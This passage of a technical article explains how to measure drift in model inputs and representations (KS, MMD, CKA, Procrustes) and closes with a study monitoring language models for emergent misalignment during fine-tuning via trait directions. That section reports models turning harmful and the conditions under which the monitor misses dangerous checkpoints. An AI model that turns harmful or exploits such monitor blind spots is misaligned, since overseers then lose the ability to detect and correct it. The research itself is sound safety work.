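Freezing an encoder keeps its features compatible with every stored probe and index, but new inputs may require distinctions that the encoder never learned. Updating the encoder can teach it those distinctions, but it also changes the features that the stored probes and indexes use. These two problems can develop at very different speeds. With refitted heads, RoBERTa's frozen features worked almost as well on product reviews three years later, whereas a single round of fine-tuning greatly reduced the performance of many of Duan's stored probes.

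The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but if many downstream models share an encoder, refitting their heads is the safer first step. If the refitted heads no longer perform well enough on current data, the operator may need a new encoder. Keeping the old encoder available during the change lets the operator run both on the same inputs, which is necessary for fitting any map from the new features to the old ones.

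## How is drift in the features of incoming data measured?

A monitor detects input-driven drift, where the encoder stays fixed, by comparing the features of a window of recent inputs with those of a reference window from a period of normal operation. The comparison needs no labels, so an operator can run it long before the correct answers arrive. It is a two-sample test, which assesses how plausible it is that two sets of vectors came from the same distribution.

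### From activations to an alarm

A monitor of this kind works in five steps:

1. It reads the activations at one layer for every input in both windows.
2. It reduces each vector, which may contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, to a smaller one.
3. It computes a distance between the two sets of vectors.
4. It compares the distance with a threshold, which the operator sets by computing the same distance between samples of normal data.
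5. It raises an alarm if the distance is above the threshold.

The first two steps limit what the later ones can detect, because no distance can reveal a change that doesn't affect the chosen numbers. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) monitored language models that pick an answer from a list of options. Its embedding averaged the final layer's activations over the input text and deliberately left out the options. When the list of options was altered, a monitor based on this embedding detected the change in at most 1% of cases.

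Reducing the dimension can hide changes too. Principal component analysis (PCA), a common method, keeps the directions in which its fitting data vary most. Suppose one feature normally has a standard deviation of 10 and another has 0.1, and PCA keeps only the first. A shift of 1 in the second feature is ten standard deviations, but PCA discards it before the monitor computes any distance.

Still, some reduction usually helps. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating the images or removing examples of one class. The shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the data, depending on the run. They counted how often each method detected the shift at a 5% significance level. The table shows some of the averages, grouped by the total number of images in the live window.

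| What the test compares | Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, per dimension | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The classifier's class probabilities | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, per dimension | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The classifier's predicted class | Chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels | Maximum mean discrepancy | 14% | 28% | 55% | Not run |
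| 32 features from an untrained encoder | Maximum mean discrepancy | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Output of a classifier trained to tell the windows apart | Binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The averages are low partly because some of the shifts were small. Tests on class probabilities detected the strongest noise 63% of the time with 100 images, but missed the weakest noise nine times in ten even with 10,000. The untrained encoder did slightly better than a trained one, so having fewer dimensions seems to have mattered more here than choosing them well. Rabanser and colleagues did not test the vector that enters the head, which is what most discussions of representation drift are about.

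### What each distance measures

Two changes in a single feature show how the distances differ. The feature normally follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the live data, the mean rises to 0.5 in one case and the standard deviation rises to 1.5 in the other.

**Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) tests** take one feature at a time. With $F(v)$ for the share of a window's values that are at most $v$, the statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

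$$Z = \sup_v \left|F_{\text{ref}}(v) - F_{\text{live}}(v)\right|$$

This takes little compute, since it only requires sorting the values of each feature. But 512 features mean 512 tests, and at a 5% significance level about 26 of them would give a false alarm on normal data. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers it to $0.05/512 \approx 0.0001$ for each feature. With 500 examples in each window, this raises the value of $Z$ that triggers an alarm from about 0.09 to 0.14. If only one feature changes, the corrected test will usually catch the higher mean, which gives a $Z$ of about 0.20, but miss the wider spread, which gives about 0.10.

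KS tests on single features can't detect a change in how features vary together. If two uncorrelated features become strongly correlated while each keeps its own mean and spread, every $Z$ stays near zero. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) found that the corrected KS test is very suitable when the means of all features shift, and that using information from earlier detections brought no significant improvement in that case.

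**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares whole vectors. It starts from a kernel, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

$$k(a,b) = e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/\sigma}, \qquad \text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}_{\text{ref,ref}} + \overline{k}_{\text{live,live}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{ref,live}}$$

Each $\overline{k}$ is an average over pairs of different vectors. If both windows come from the same distribution, a live vector is on average as similar to reference vectors as to other live ones, and the terms cancel.

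The computation MMD requires grows with the square of the window size. Two windows of 1,000 vectors contain about two million pairs, so Rabanser and colleagues ran MMD on no more than 1,000 live images. A faster version gives each vector a fixed list of random features whose products approximate the kernel, then compares the two windows' averages. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) tested this with 500 random features on synthetic 768-dimensional embeddings, with 500 vectors in each group. The approximate values were too high, but they led to the same decisions as exact MMD in all three scenarios.

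With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, MMD can detect any difference between two distributions. With the limited data in a real window, its sensitivity depends heavily on $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is very large, only a difference in means has a noticeable effect, and if it is very small, all vectors look equally dissimilar and the estimate is mostly noise. A common choice is the median distance between the vectors, but even then the test becomes weaker as the number of dimensions grows.

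**The Fréchet distance** summarises each window by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how features vary together:

$$d^2 = \lVert\mu_{\text{ref}}-\mu_{\text{live}}\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_{\text{ref}}+\Sigma_{\text{live}}-2(\Sigma_{\text{ref}}\Sigma_{\text{live}})^{1/2}\right)$$

For a single feature, this score is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Raising the mean by 0.5 gives $0.5^2 + 0^2 = 0.25$, and raising the standard deviation by 0.5 gives the same result, $0^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.25$. The score therefore can't distinguish these two changes, which may have different causes and need different repairs. Reporting the two terms separately shows which change occurred and requires no extra computation.

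The Fréchet distance detects new correlations. If the correlation between two features with standard deviation 1 rises from 0 to 0.9, $d^2$ is 0.61. But it ignores everything beyond means and covariances. If a feature switches from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to only the values −1 and 1, equally often, its mean and standard deviation don't change, so $d^2$ is zero. The KS statistic for the same change is 0.34.

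The matrix root also makes the Fréchet distance slow to compute for long vectors, since the usual methods take time proportional to the cube of the number of features. Small windows inflate the distance. With 512 independent features of standard deviation 1 and 1,000 examples per window, chance differences between the means add about 1.0 to $d^2$ even when nothing has changed.

**A domain classifier** learns to tell live vectors from reference vectors. The monitor trains it on half of each window and tests it on the other half. Accuracy significantly above 50% shows the windows differ. At the 5% level, this requires at least 59 correct predictions out of 100, or about 50.8% of 10,000. Kang and colleagues used such a classifier to measure how unfamiliar their test data were.

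A classifier trained to separate two windows of data can pick up any difference it is able to learn, including changes in correlations and many small shifts that are noticeable only in combination. It has to be retrained for every comparison, and Rabanser and colleagues found that it does poorly with 100 examples or fewer. If it fails to separate the windows, it may just have been too simple or had too little data.

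Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, object that a domain classifier signals a change without showing what changed. Rabanser and colleagues' partial solution is to look at the examples that the classifier most confidently assigns to the live window. Testing each input feature separately makes a change easier to locate but can miss some changes. Zafar and colleagues added slight noise to data about criminal defendants. A column-by-column detector did not pick up the noise in the defendants' ages, although the model's false-positive rate rose. Their models were decision-tree ensembles for tabular data, not neural networks.

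**Nearest-neighbour distance** scores each input by the distance from its feature vector to the $k$-th closest vector in a stored reference set. An exact search compares each new input with the entire set, which takes about five million multiplications for 10,000 stored vectors of 512 numbers. The score is high for inputs unlike anything in the reference set. It can't detect a change in the proportions of familiar inputs, because each of them still has close neighbours. If the live data shrink into a small region of the reference data, the distances may even fall.

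**The population stability index (PSI)** comes from banking. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe how banks use it to check whether current customers still resemble those on whose data the bank built a credit-scoring model. An analyst sorts a feature or a score into bins and compares the live share $p_i$ of each bin with its reference share $q_i$:

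$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

*Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, gives the usual thresholds for the population stability index: a value below 0.1 indicates a very slight change, 0.1 to 0.2 a minor one, and above 0.2 a significant one. If a split between two bins moves from 50/50 to 60/40, the index is $0.1\ln 1.2 - 0.1\ln 0.8 \approx 0.04$, which is well below 0.1 even though a tenth of the examples have moved from one bin to the other.

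PSI takes almost no compute, but what it can detect depends on the bins. With two bins divided at zero, the feature with the wider spread still has half its values in each bin, so its PSI is exactly zero. Using more bins can reveal more changes, but each bin then holds fewer examples, and a single empty bin makes the PSI infinite.

**Tests on predicted labels** ignore the features and count the network's answers. If the reference shares predict $E_c$ answers of class $c$ and the live window contains $O_c$, the chi-squared statistic is

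$$X^2 = \sum_c \frac{(O_c - E_c)^2}{E_c}$$

This method takes as little computation as PSI and works even if an operator has access only to the model's outputs. It misses any change that leaves the proportion of each answer the same, including one in which the network confuses two classes equally often in both directions.

The following table applies five of these measures to the two changes in a single feature. The values are for unlimited data.

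| Measure | Live mean 0.5 | Live standard deviation 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| KS statistic | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Squared MMD, with $\sigma = 1$ | 0.044 | 0.033 |
| Squared Fréchet distance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy of the best possible domain classifier | 59.9% | 59.7% |
| PSI, two bins divided at zero | 0.15 | 0 |

The two changes are almost equally large when measured with the classifier, but a monitor that uses KS tests or a coarse PSI would respond mainly to the change in the mean.

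### Where to set the threshold

To interpret a distance of 0.25, one needs to know how large the distance is when nothing has changed. The standard method is a permutation test, which pools the vectors from the two windows, splits them at random into two new groups of the same sizes, and computes the distance again. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

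A permutation test treats every example as independent, but deployed models rarely receive independent data. Recordings from one morning share the same birds, weather and microphone, so two ordinary mornings differ more than two random halves of the pooled recordings would. The test then reports drift when only the day has changed. A safer method is to compute the distances between many pairs of whole mornings from the normal period and set the threshold at a high percentile, such as the 99th. This also accounts for the upward bias in the Fréchet distance and approximate MMD, provided that the window sizes and the method stay the same.

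The number of false alarms also depends on how often a monitor tests for drift. A monitor that tests once an hour at the 5% significance level will raise about 438 false alarms a year. At the 0.1% level it will raise about nine, but it will need larger changes or longer windows to detect drift.

Fixed rules such as the PSI levels avoid these calculations but ignore the sample size. With ten equal bins and only 50 live examples, chance alone usually pushes the index above 0.1. Significance tests, by contrast, become too sensitive as the sample grows. A move from 50/50 to 60/40 gives an $X^2$ of 4 in a window of 100, just above the 5% threshold of 3.84, and 400 in a window of 10,000. With enough data, even a move to 51/49 becomes significant. du Pisanie and colleagues note that critics attack both approaches, and they propose effect sizes, which measure how large a change is and don't grow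 with the sample. None of these thresholds shows how large a change has to be before it matters for accuracy.

### When the data never settle

Windowed tests work best when data are stable, change once, and become stable again. When data shift continuously, the monitor's results depend largely on the choice of reference window.

Comparing each day's data with the previous day's can miss gradual drift, because the reference moves with the data. Suppose a feature's mean rises by 0.01 standard deviations a day, and each day brings 1,000 examples. The true difference between consecutive days is always 0.01, while the chance variation in the measured difference is about 0.045. A test at the 5% level then raises an alarm on 5.6% of days, compared with 5% if the data were not changing. After a year the mean has moved by 3.65 standard deviations without any daily comparison standing out.

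If the monitor compares each day's data with the first day's, the difference typically crosses the threshold on about the ninth day. Soon afterwards, the monitor raises an alarm every day for as long as the drift continues. Each alarm is correct, since the data do differ from the reference, but the operator learns nothing new after the first few.

*Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (2024) compares learned embeddings of data from consecutive periods. *Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers* (2020) compares each batch of features with a fixed training set. Its authors had compared consecutive batches in an earlier design, and they expected the fixed baseline to make changes easier to identify.

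A third design changes the reference only when the model is updated. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026), which predicts quality in an industrial sintering process, measures drift with MMD and replaces the reference window only after an alarm has led to fine-tuning. The monitor therefore always compares incoming data with data that the current model fits, so slow drift can build up until it triggers an update, after which the alarms stop. With a frozen encoder, an operator could replace the reference each time the head is refitted. If an update fails, however, the new data become the monitor's reference for normal while the model still handles them badly.

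Seasonal variation complicates any choice of reference data. A reference from May makes November data look abnormal, and a reference covering a whole year is so varied that it can hide a real change in May. An operator with several years of data can compare each month with the same month in earlier years. For slow drift, plotting the distance from a fixed reference over time may also be more useful than using it to trigger an alarm. Garg and colleagues tracked Flickr photographs this way and found that their distance from the earliest ones kept growing.

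### Adding up small deviations

Sequential methods don't judge each window separately. They accumulate evidence as inputs arrive. The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It needs one number per input, such as the nearest-neighbour distance or the model's confidence. Let $x_t$ be that number, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal data. The monitor keeps a running total

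$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ pulls the total back towards zero while the data are normal. If the mean of $x_t$ rises above $k$, the total climbs.

With $k = 0.25$ and $h = 8$, a lasting rise of 0.5 in the mean triggers an alarm after about 29 inputs on average. No single input would reveal this rise, because it is small compared with the ordinary variation between inputs. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, data without drift trigger a false alarm about once every 740 inputs. Raising $h$ makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. A second total, with the sign of $x_t$ reversed, detects falls in the mean.

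CUSUM doesn't require choosing a window length, but it still needs a reference, because the rescaling of $x_t$ depends on what counts as normal. A lasting change smaller than $k$ doesn't accumulate reliably. Under endless drift, the monitor resets after each alarm and soon raises another, like a windowed test with a fixed reference.

Saeed and colleagues compared CUSUM with windowed tests on streams of 200 normal inputs followed by 200 shifted ones. They used Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The table gives the share of streams in which each monitor detected the shift, with the smaller model first.

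| Monitor | New subject matter | Requests that fit no option | Changed class proportions | Altered options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on nearest-neighbour distance | 97%, 98% | 98%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 1%, 0% |
| CUSUM on the model's confidence | 98%, 97% | 98%, 94% | 0%, 0% | 34%, 8% |
| KS test on a learned risk score | 97%, 99% | 100%, 96% | 0%, 0% | 31%, 33% |
| Chi-squared test on predicted labels | 97%, 94% | 94%, 98% | 95%, 99% | 70%, 64% |

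CUSUM on nearest-neighbour distance detected new subject matter after 11 or 12 inputs on average. The label test needed about 36 inputs to detect a change in class proportions, which the other monitors missed completely.

Saeed and colleagues conclude that signals based on confidence or embeddings cannot detect changes in the proportions of different kinds of input, because each input still looks normal. This is true of the monitors they tried, which all score inputs one at a time. A test that compares whole windows of embeddings can detect such changes, because more vectors fall in some regions and fewer in others, but it may need a lot of data. When Rabanser and colleagues removed examples of one class, MMD on the untrained encoder's features detected the change only 30% of the time with 1,000 images.

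Saeed and colleagues set every threshold so that at most 5% of normal streams would raise an alarm, and the measured false alarm rates were close to that. On 50 fresh streams, the rates ranged from 2% to 10% across the twelve combinations of monitor and model, with an average of 5.2%. They describe their calibration as somewhat optimistic, but 10% is only 5 streams out of 50, which would happen by chance about one time in ten if the true rate were 5%. A more serious limitation is that every shift began abruptly at the 201st input, so the high detection rates don't carry over to slow drift.

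### What operators actually use

Comparing embeddings is much less prominent in practice than in research on drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources on monitoring real deployments, including 37 academic sources and 39 websites of monitoring tools. The most widely described techniques are basic: setting thresholds, instrumenting the system to collect data, sending automatic alerts and displaying dashboards.

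The sources mostly describe detecting problems by checking metrics against thresholds, measuring distances between distributions, applying fixed rules, and asking a language model to judge another model's output. They also describe significance tests and trained classifiers. They give less attention to comparing embeddings, for which Naveed and colleagues cite two monitoring tools as examples, the commercial platform Arize AI and the open-source Evidently AI. "Feature drift" is one of the most frequently monitored properties in the review, but there too it means a change in the model's inputs.

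One reason may be the cost of computing and storing embeddings for all live traffic. Naveed and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with detecting drift in embeddings at all. Fifteen sources report that badly chosen thresholds produce so many alerts that engineers start ignoring them, and nine report that it is difficult to tell drift from seasonal variation, batch effects or noise.

Because the sample includes so many tool websites, these counts partly reflect what vendors choose to advertise, and they may understate techniques that are common inside companies that never write about them. The review also found little evidence that the monitors work. Of the 78 sources that present a tool or method, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and 9 report tests in live production.

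## How is a change in the network's own representation measured?

To measure model-driven drift, an operator runs the same $n$ test inputs through the old and new versions of the model. This gives two tables of features, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and one column per feature. The same row in both tables comes from the same input, so the operator can see how each input's vector changed. A monitor that compares reference and live windows can't do this, because the windows contain different inputs.

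The simplest measure is the average distance between matching rows, but it counts every movement as a change. Many updates partly rotate or rescale the features, and a refitted head can undo that. Most measures therefore ignore certain transformations.

### Three measures and what they ignore

The formulas for the first two measures assume that the operator has subtracted each column's average. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the most widely used measure, compares how the inputs relate to one another in each version. For every pair of inputs, take the inner product of their feature vectors, which is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. This gives one $n \times n$ table per version, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

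$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. It doesn't change when the features are rotated or reflected, because every inner product stays the same, or when all features are multiplied by the same constant, because the constant cancels out.

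CKA does change if an update stretches some features more than others. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which introduced CKA to the study of neural networks, gives the reason for this sensitivity. If there are at least as many features as inputs, a measure that ignores every invertible linear map gives the same result for any two sets of features.

Procrustes distance looks for the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings the old features as close as possible to the new ones:

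$$d^2 = \min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert XR - Y\rVert^2$$

Rotations and reflections don't change the distance $d$. If the operator first scales both tables to a norm of 1, uniform scaling doesn't change it either, and $1 - d^2/2$ is a similarity with a maximum of 1.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, computes the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs in each version of the network, then correlates the two lists of distances, usually by rank. If the distances are straight-line distances, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling don't affect the result. With rank correlation, neither does any other distortion that keeps the distances in the same order, but *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that such a distortion can change CKA.

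### An update that swaps two features

Suppose a network has two features. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second is 3 or −3, independently of the class, and all four combinations are equally common. A stored head that classifies by the sign of the first feature is always right. An update then swaps the two features.

With one input of each kind, $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert^2$ is $4^2 + 36^2 = 1{,}312$. The product in the denominator has the same value, so CKA is exactly 1. *POUR* (2025) shows that the same happens for every rotation or reflection $R$, because $(XR)(XR)^\top = XX^\top$. Procrustes and RSA also show no change. But the stored head now uses the irrelevant feature, so its accuracy falls to 50%, while a refitted head is still right every time.

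One alternative update to the original network sets the first feature to zero for every input, which destroys all information about the class. Another adds 10 to the second feature for every input in the first class, but doesn't change the feature that the stored head uses.

| Update | CKA | Procrustes similarity | RSA | Stored head | Refitted head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the features | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
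| Set the first feature to zero | 0.994 | 0.949 | 0.87 | 50% | 50% |
| Move one class along the second feature | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.25 | 100% | 100% |

All three measures give a higher similarity for the update that destroys the useful information than for the one that harms neither head. Losing the first feature barely lowers CKA, because CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance. The second feature has 9 times the variance of the first, so it counts 81 times as much.

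The right measure therefore depends on how the features are used. A pure rotation of the features affects a stored head, but refitting the head compensates for the rotation, so only a loss of usable information affects a refitted head.

### When CKA misleads

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general version of the last row. Let a group $S$ contain a share $\rho$ of the inputs, with $\rho$ at most one half, and let an update move $S$ ever further from the rest in any direction. Then

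$$\text{CKA} \;\to\; \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\text{mean of } S\rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the original features along their principal directions and $D$ is their effective number of dimensions. In the example, the three factors are 1, 0.1 and 1.10, so CKA would eventually fall to 0.11 while the stored head remained perfect.

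If the features of one typical input out of 10,000 move very far and $D$ is 100, CKA falls to about 0.001, even though the features of the other 9,999 stay the same. Davari and colleagues also trained networks to reach chosen CKA values, high or low, with little change in their outputs.

CKA can also stay high after a representation is damaged. Davari and colleagues cite *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) for the finding that CKA barely changes when low-variance directions are removed, even if removing them makes probes much less accurate. The 2021 paper ranked measures by how well they tracked differences in what networks can do. Procrustes did consistently well, while CKA often did poorly.

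Too few test inputs can also raise CKA. For two unrelated sets of random features, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of inputs. With 4,096 features and 200 inputs, that is 0.95. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a debiased version that removes this effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong noise in irrelevant directions can also push CKA between otherwise identical representations close to zero.

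No other measure is reliably better than CKA. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 measures on 14 kinds of network for images, text and graphs. Some tests checked whether networks whose features scored as less similar also gave less similar predictions. Others checked whether a measure could separate groups of networks that had learned different things, such as real labels and random ones. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for vision was Jaccard similarity, which counts how many of an input's nearest neighbours stay the same. Procrustes ranked in the top half for all three.

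A similarity measure can rank high and still correlate only weakly with performance. For BERT models classifying film reviews, CKA had a correlation of 0.48 with differences in output probabilities and −0.06 with differences in accuracy. Klabunde and colleagues compared separately trained networks, so their rankings may not apply to one network before and after an update.

*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) is closer to that case, because it reset single layers of trained networks to their initial weights or to random ones. CKA predicted the resulting accuracy less well than either the disagreement between activations or the divergence between output probabilities, both of which are more direct measures.

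### *The Geometric Canary* on real updates

*The Geometric Canary* compares 23 pairs of language models with up to 7 billion parameters. In nearly all of them, the second model is an instruction-tuned version of the first. (The exception is Pythia, whose second model is a base model trained on data without duplicates.) For four sets of 50 prompts, the paper averaged each model's final-layer features over the tokens and computed the cosine distance between every pair of prompts. Its drift score is

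$$\text{drift} = 1 - \rho_s(\text{distances in the old model},\; \text{distances in the new model})$$

where $\rho_s$ is the rank correlation. The average drift was 25.1%, compared with 12.9% for $1 - \text{CKA}$. The gap was widest for Llama models (34.0% and 6.5%) and small for BLOOM models.

The paper attributes the higher score to its stability statistic, Shesha, which responds to rotations that CKA ignores. Shesha splits one model's features into two random halves, computes the distances within each half, and correlates the two sets of distances. But the drift score correlates two full distance matrices without splitting the features, which is ordinary RSA. Rotations don't change cosine distances, so the drift score would be zero for the swapped features. Even the split-half statistic would miss that swap on average, because every feature is equally likely to fall in either half.

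The factor of two doesn't show that the score is more sensitive, since the two scales differ. When the paper added random noise to the features, its score was 1.5 to 1.7 times as high as $1 - \text{CKA}$ at every noise level. The difference in scale is too small to explain Llama's ratio of 5.2, but chat templates, which wrap a prompt in extra tokens, may explain it. The paper applied a template to every model that had one. If only the instruction-tuned model in a pair had a template, the two models received different inputs, and some of the measured drift came from that difference.

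The early-warning result has a similar weakness. The paper gradually added noise to 26 sentence-embedding models and recorded when each measure passed 5%. The paper's score passed first in 19 models and tied with CKA in seven, but a measure with higher values will reach the same threshold sooner. All three measures tracked the loss of accuracy about equally well, with correlations of 0.927 for the paper's score, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes.

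The paper also reports that Procrustes raises about six times as many false alarms as its own score, where a false alarm is one raised when accuracy has fallen by less than 1%. A chart caption gives rates of 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for the paper's score, from 124 observations of models with small LoRA changes. The main text cites the same chart but gives 44% and 7.3%, with no sample size or explanation of the difference, so the caption's figures are better documented. The main text also gives CKA a rate of 7.3%, so the paper's score has no advantage over CKA in false alarms.

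Many of the false alarms probably come from using the same threshold for measures with different scales. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives that $1 - \text{CKA}$ grows with the square of a small perturbation. The noise tests in *The Geometric Canary* fit this. Doubling the noise from 0.01 to 0.02 roughly quadrupled $1 - \text{CKA}$, from 0.2% to 0.7%, and the paper's own score, from 0.3% to 1.2%, but it only doubled the Procrustes value, from 1.9% to 3.7%. Small changes therefore produce much larger Procrustes values, so a 5% threshold is far stricter for Procrustes than for the other two measures.

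The measures perform similarly in comparisons that don't depend on a shared threshold. For detecting harmful LoRA changes, the paper's score had a ROC-AUC of 0.990, Procrustes 0.988 and CKA 0.987. With the false alarm rate fixed at 5%, the paper's score detected 90.2% of the harmful changes and Procrustes 85.4%.

### Measures that specify the reader

An operator with labelled test inputs can measure the effect on a particular head directly. Let $A_{\text{old}}$ be its accuracy before the update, $A_{\text{stored}}$ the accuracy of the same head on the new features, and $A_{\text{refit}}$ the accuracy of a new head fitted to them. Then

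$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{stored}} = (A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{refit}}) + (A_{\text{refit}} - A_{\text{stored}})$$

The first term on the right is the loss that refitting can't repair, and the second is the loss from using an outdated head. Swapping the two features makes the first term 0 points and the second 50, while setting the first feature to zero makes them 50 and 0. In Duan's tests of fine-tuned language models, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so nearly all of it was of the second kind. The result applies only to the target that the labels describe.

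Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, generalise this idea. They choose a set $\mathcal{V}$ of maps that a reader may apply to the features, such as rotations or all linear maps, and ask how well one representation can then replace another. Their first score concerns a task. It passes the features $z_1$ through the best permitted map $s$, gives the result to the head $h_2$ that normally reads $z_2$, and compares accuracies:

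$$S_{\text{task}}(z_1 \to z_2) = \frac{\text{accuracy of } h_2 \text{ on } s(z_1)}{\text{accuracy of } h_2 \text{ on } z_2}$$

The second score needs no labels. It is the share of the variance in $z_2$ that the best permitted map can rebuild from $z_1$:

$$S_{\text{rep}}(z_1 \to z_2) = 1 - \min_{\psi \in \mathcal{V}} \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_2 - \psi(z_1)\rVert^2}{\text{Var}(z_2)}$$

The swap is harmless to a reader that may rotate or reflect the features, for which $S_{\text{rep}}$ is 1. It is severe for a reader that must use the features as they are, such as a stored head. For that reader, the average squared error is 20 and the variance is 10, so the score is 1 − 20/10 = −1.

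Computing the scores in both directions shows which version lost information. When the update sets the first feature to zero, a linear map can rebuild the new features perfectly from the old ones, but a map from new to old recovers only 90% of the old features' variance. The task score from new to old is 0.5, because the old head does no better than chance. Almudévar and Ortega use the lower of the two directions' scores as their overall similarity, but an operator studying an update is better off keeping both.

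They tested the theory on 58 image networks and 12,459 pairs of layers. In fully connected networks, CKA and RSA closely tracked $S_{\text{rep}}$ for a reader that can rotate and uniformly rescale the features ($R^2$ of 0.94 and 0.91). CKA is therefore a reasonable substitute for $S_{\text{rep}}$ with that reader, at least in these networks, but not with a stored head. Pairs with very similar representations almost always performed equally well on the task. Many pairs with dissimilar representations did too, because networks can differ in features that the task doesn't need.

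Layers were more interchangeable for sorting images into 20 broad categories than into 100 narrow ones, so a test on broad categories after an update can miss losses that affect finer tasks. The experiments did not include transformers.

### Movement along meaningful directions

None of these similarity scores shows what a change means. For language models, researchers have tried to measure this by tracking movement along directions associated with character traits. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced one version, persona vectors, in 2025. To find such a direction, one runs the original model with prompts that encourage a trait and prompts that discourage it, then takes the difference between the average activations $\bar h^{+}$ and $\bar h^{-}$:

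$$v = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}\rVert}, \qquad \text{movement after } k \text{ steps} = (\bar h_k - \bar h_0)^\top v$$

Here $\bar h_0$ and $\bar h_k$ are the average activations on a fixed set of neutral prompts before and during fine-tuning. The method uses only averages, so it misses changes that cancel out. In the swap example, the average feature vector is zero before and after the swap.

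Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, to monitor for emergent misalignment. This occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured movement along each direction every 10 steps on 115 prompts. A regression model fitted on four training sets converted the seven measurements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers, and the monitor raised an alarm when that rate exceeded 6%.

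They then tested the monitor on three new training sets, which gave 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous.

| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector, for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the average activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Choosing meaningful directions helped, since seven random directions missed 43.9%. The regression method also mattered. The results for the seven traits come from a random forest. A linear method using the same readings missed 16.6% and raised false alarms at 21.1% of safe checkpoints.

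The monitor gave little advance warning. In four of the 24 dangerous runs, it raised its first alarm before the misalignment rate passed 6%; in 16 it did so at the same checkpoint, and in four it did so afterwards. It is useful mainly because reading activations takes less compute than repeatedly generating and grading answers.

Nghiem and colleagues also fine-tuned models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Fine-tuning on the sensible answers moved Llama 72% as far as fine-tuning on the dangerous ones, but produced almost no misalignment. The monitor still separated the two cases, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints with 0.9% false alarms, because it used the pattern across all seven traits and not just the distance.

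It worked less well under conditions it wasn't calibrated for. With full fine-tuning of the same models, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed all of them before recalibration and 16.4% after recalibration. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

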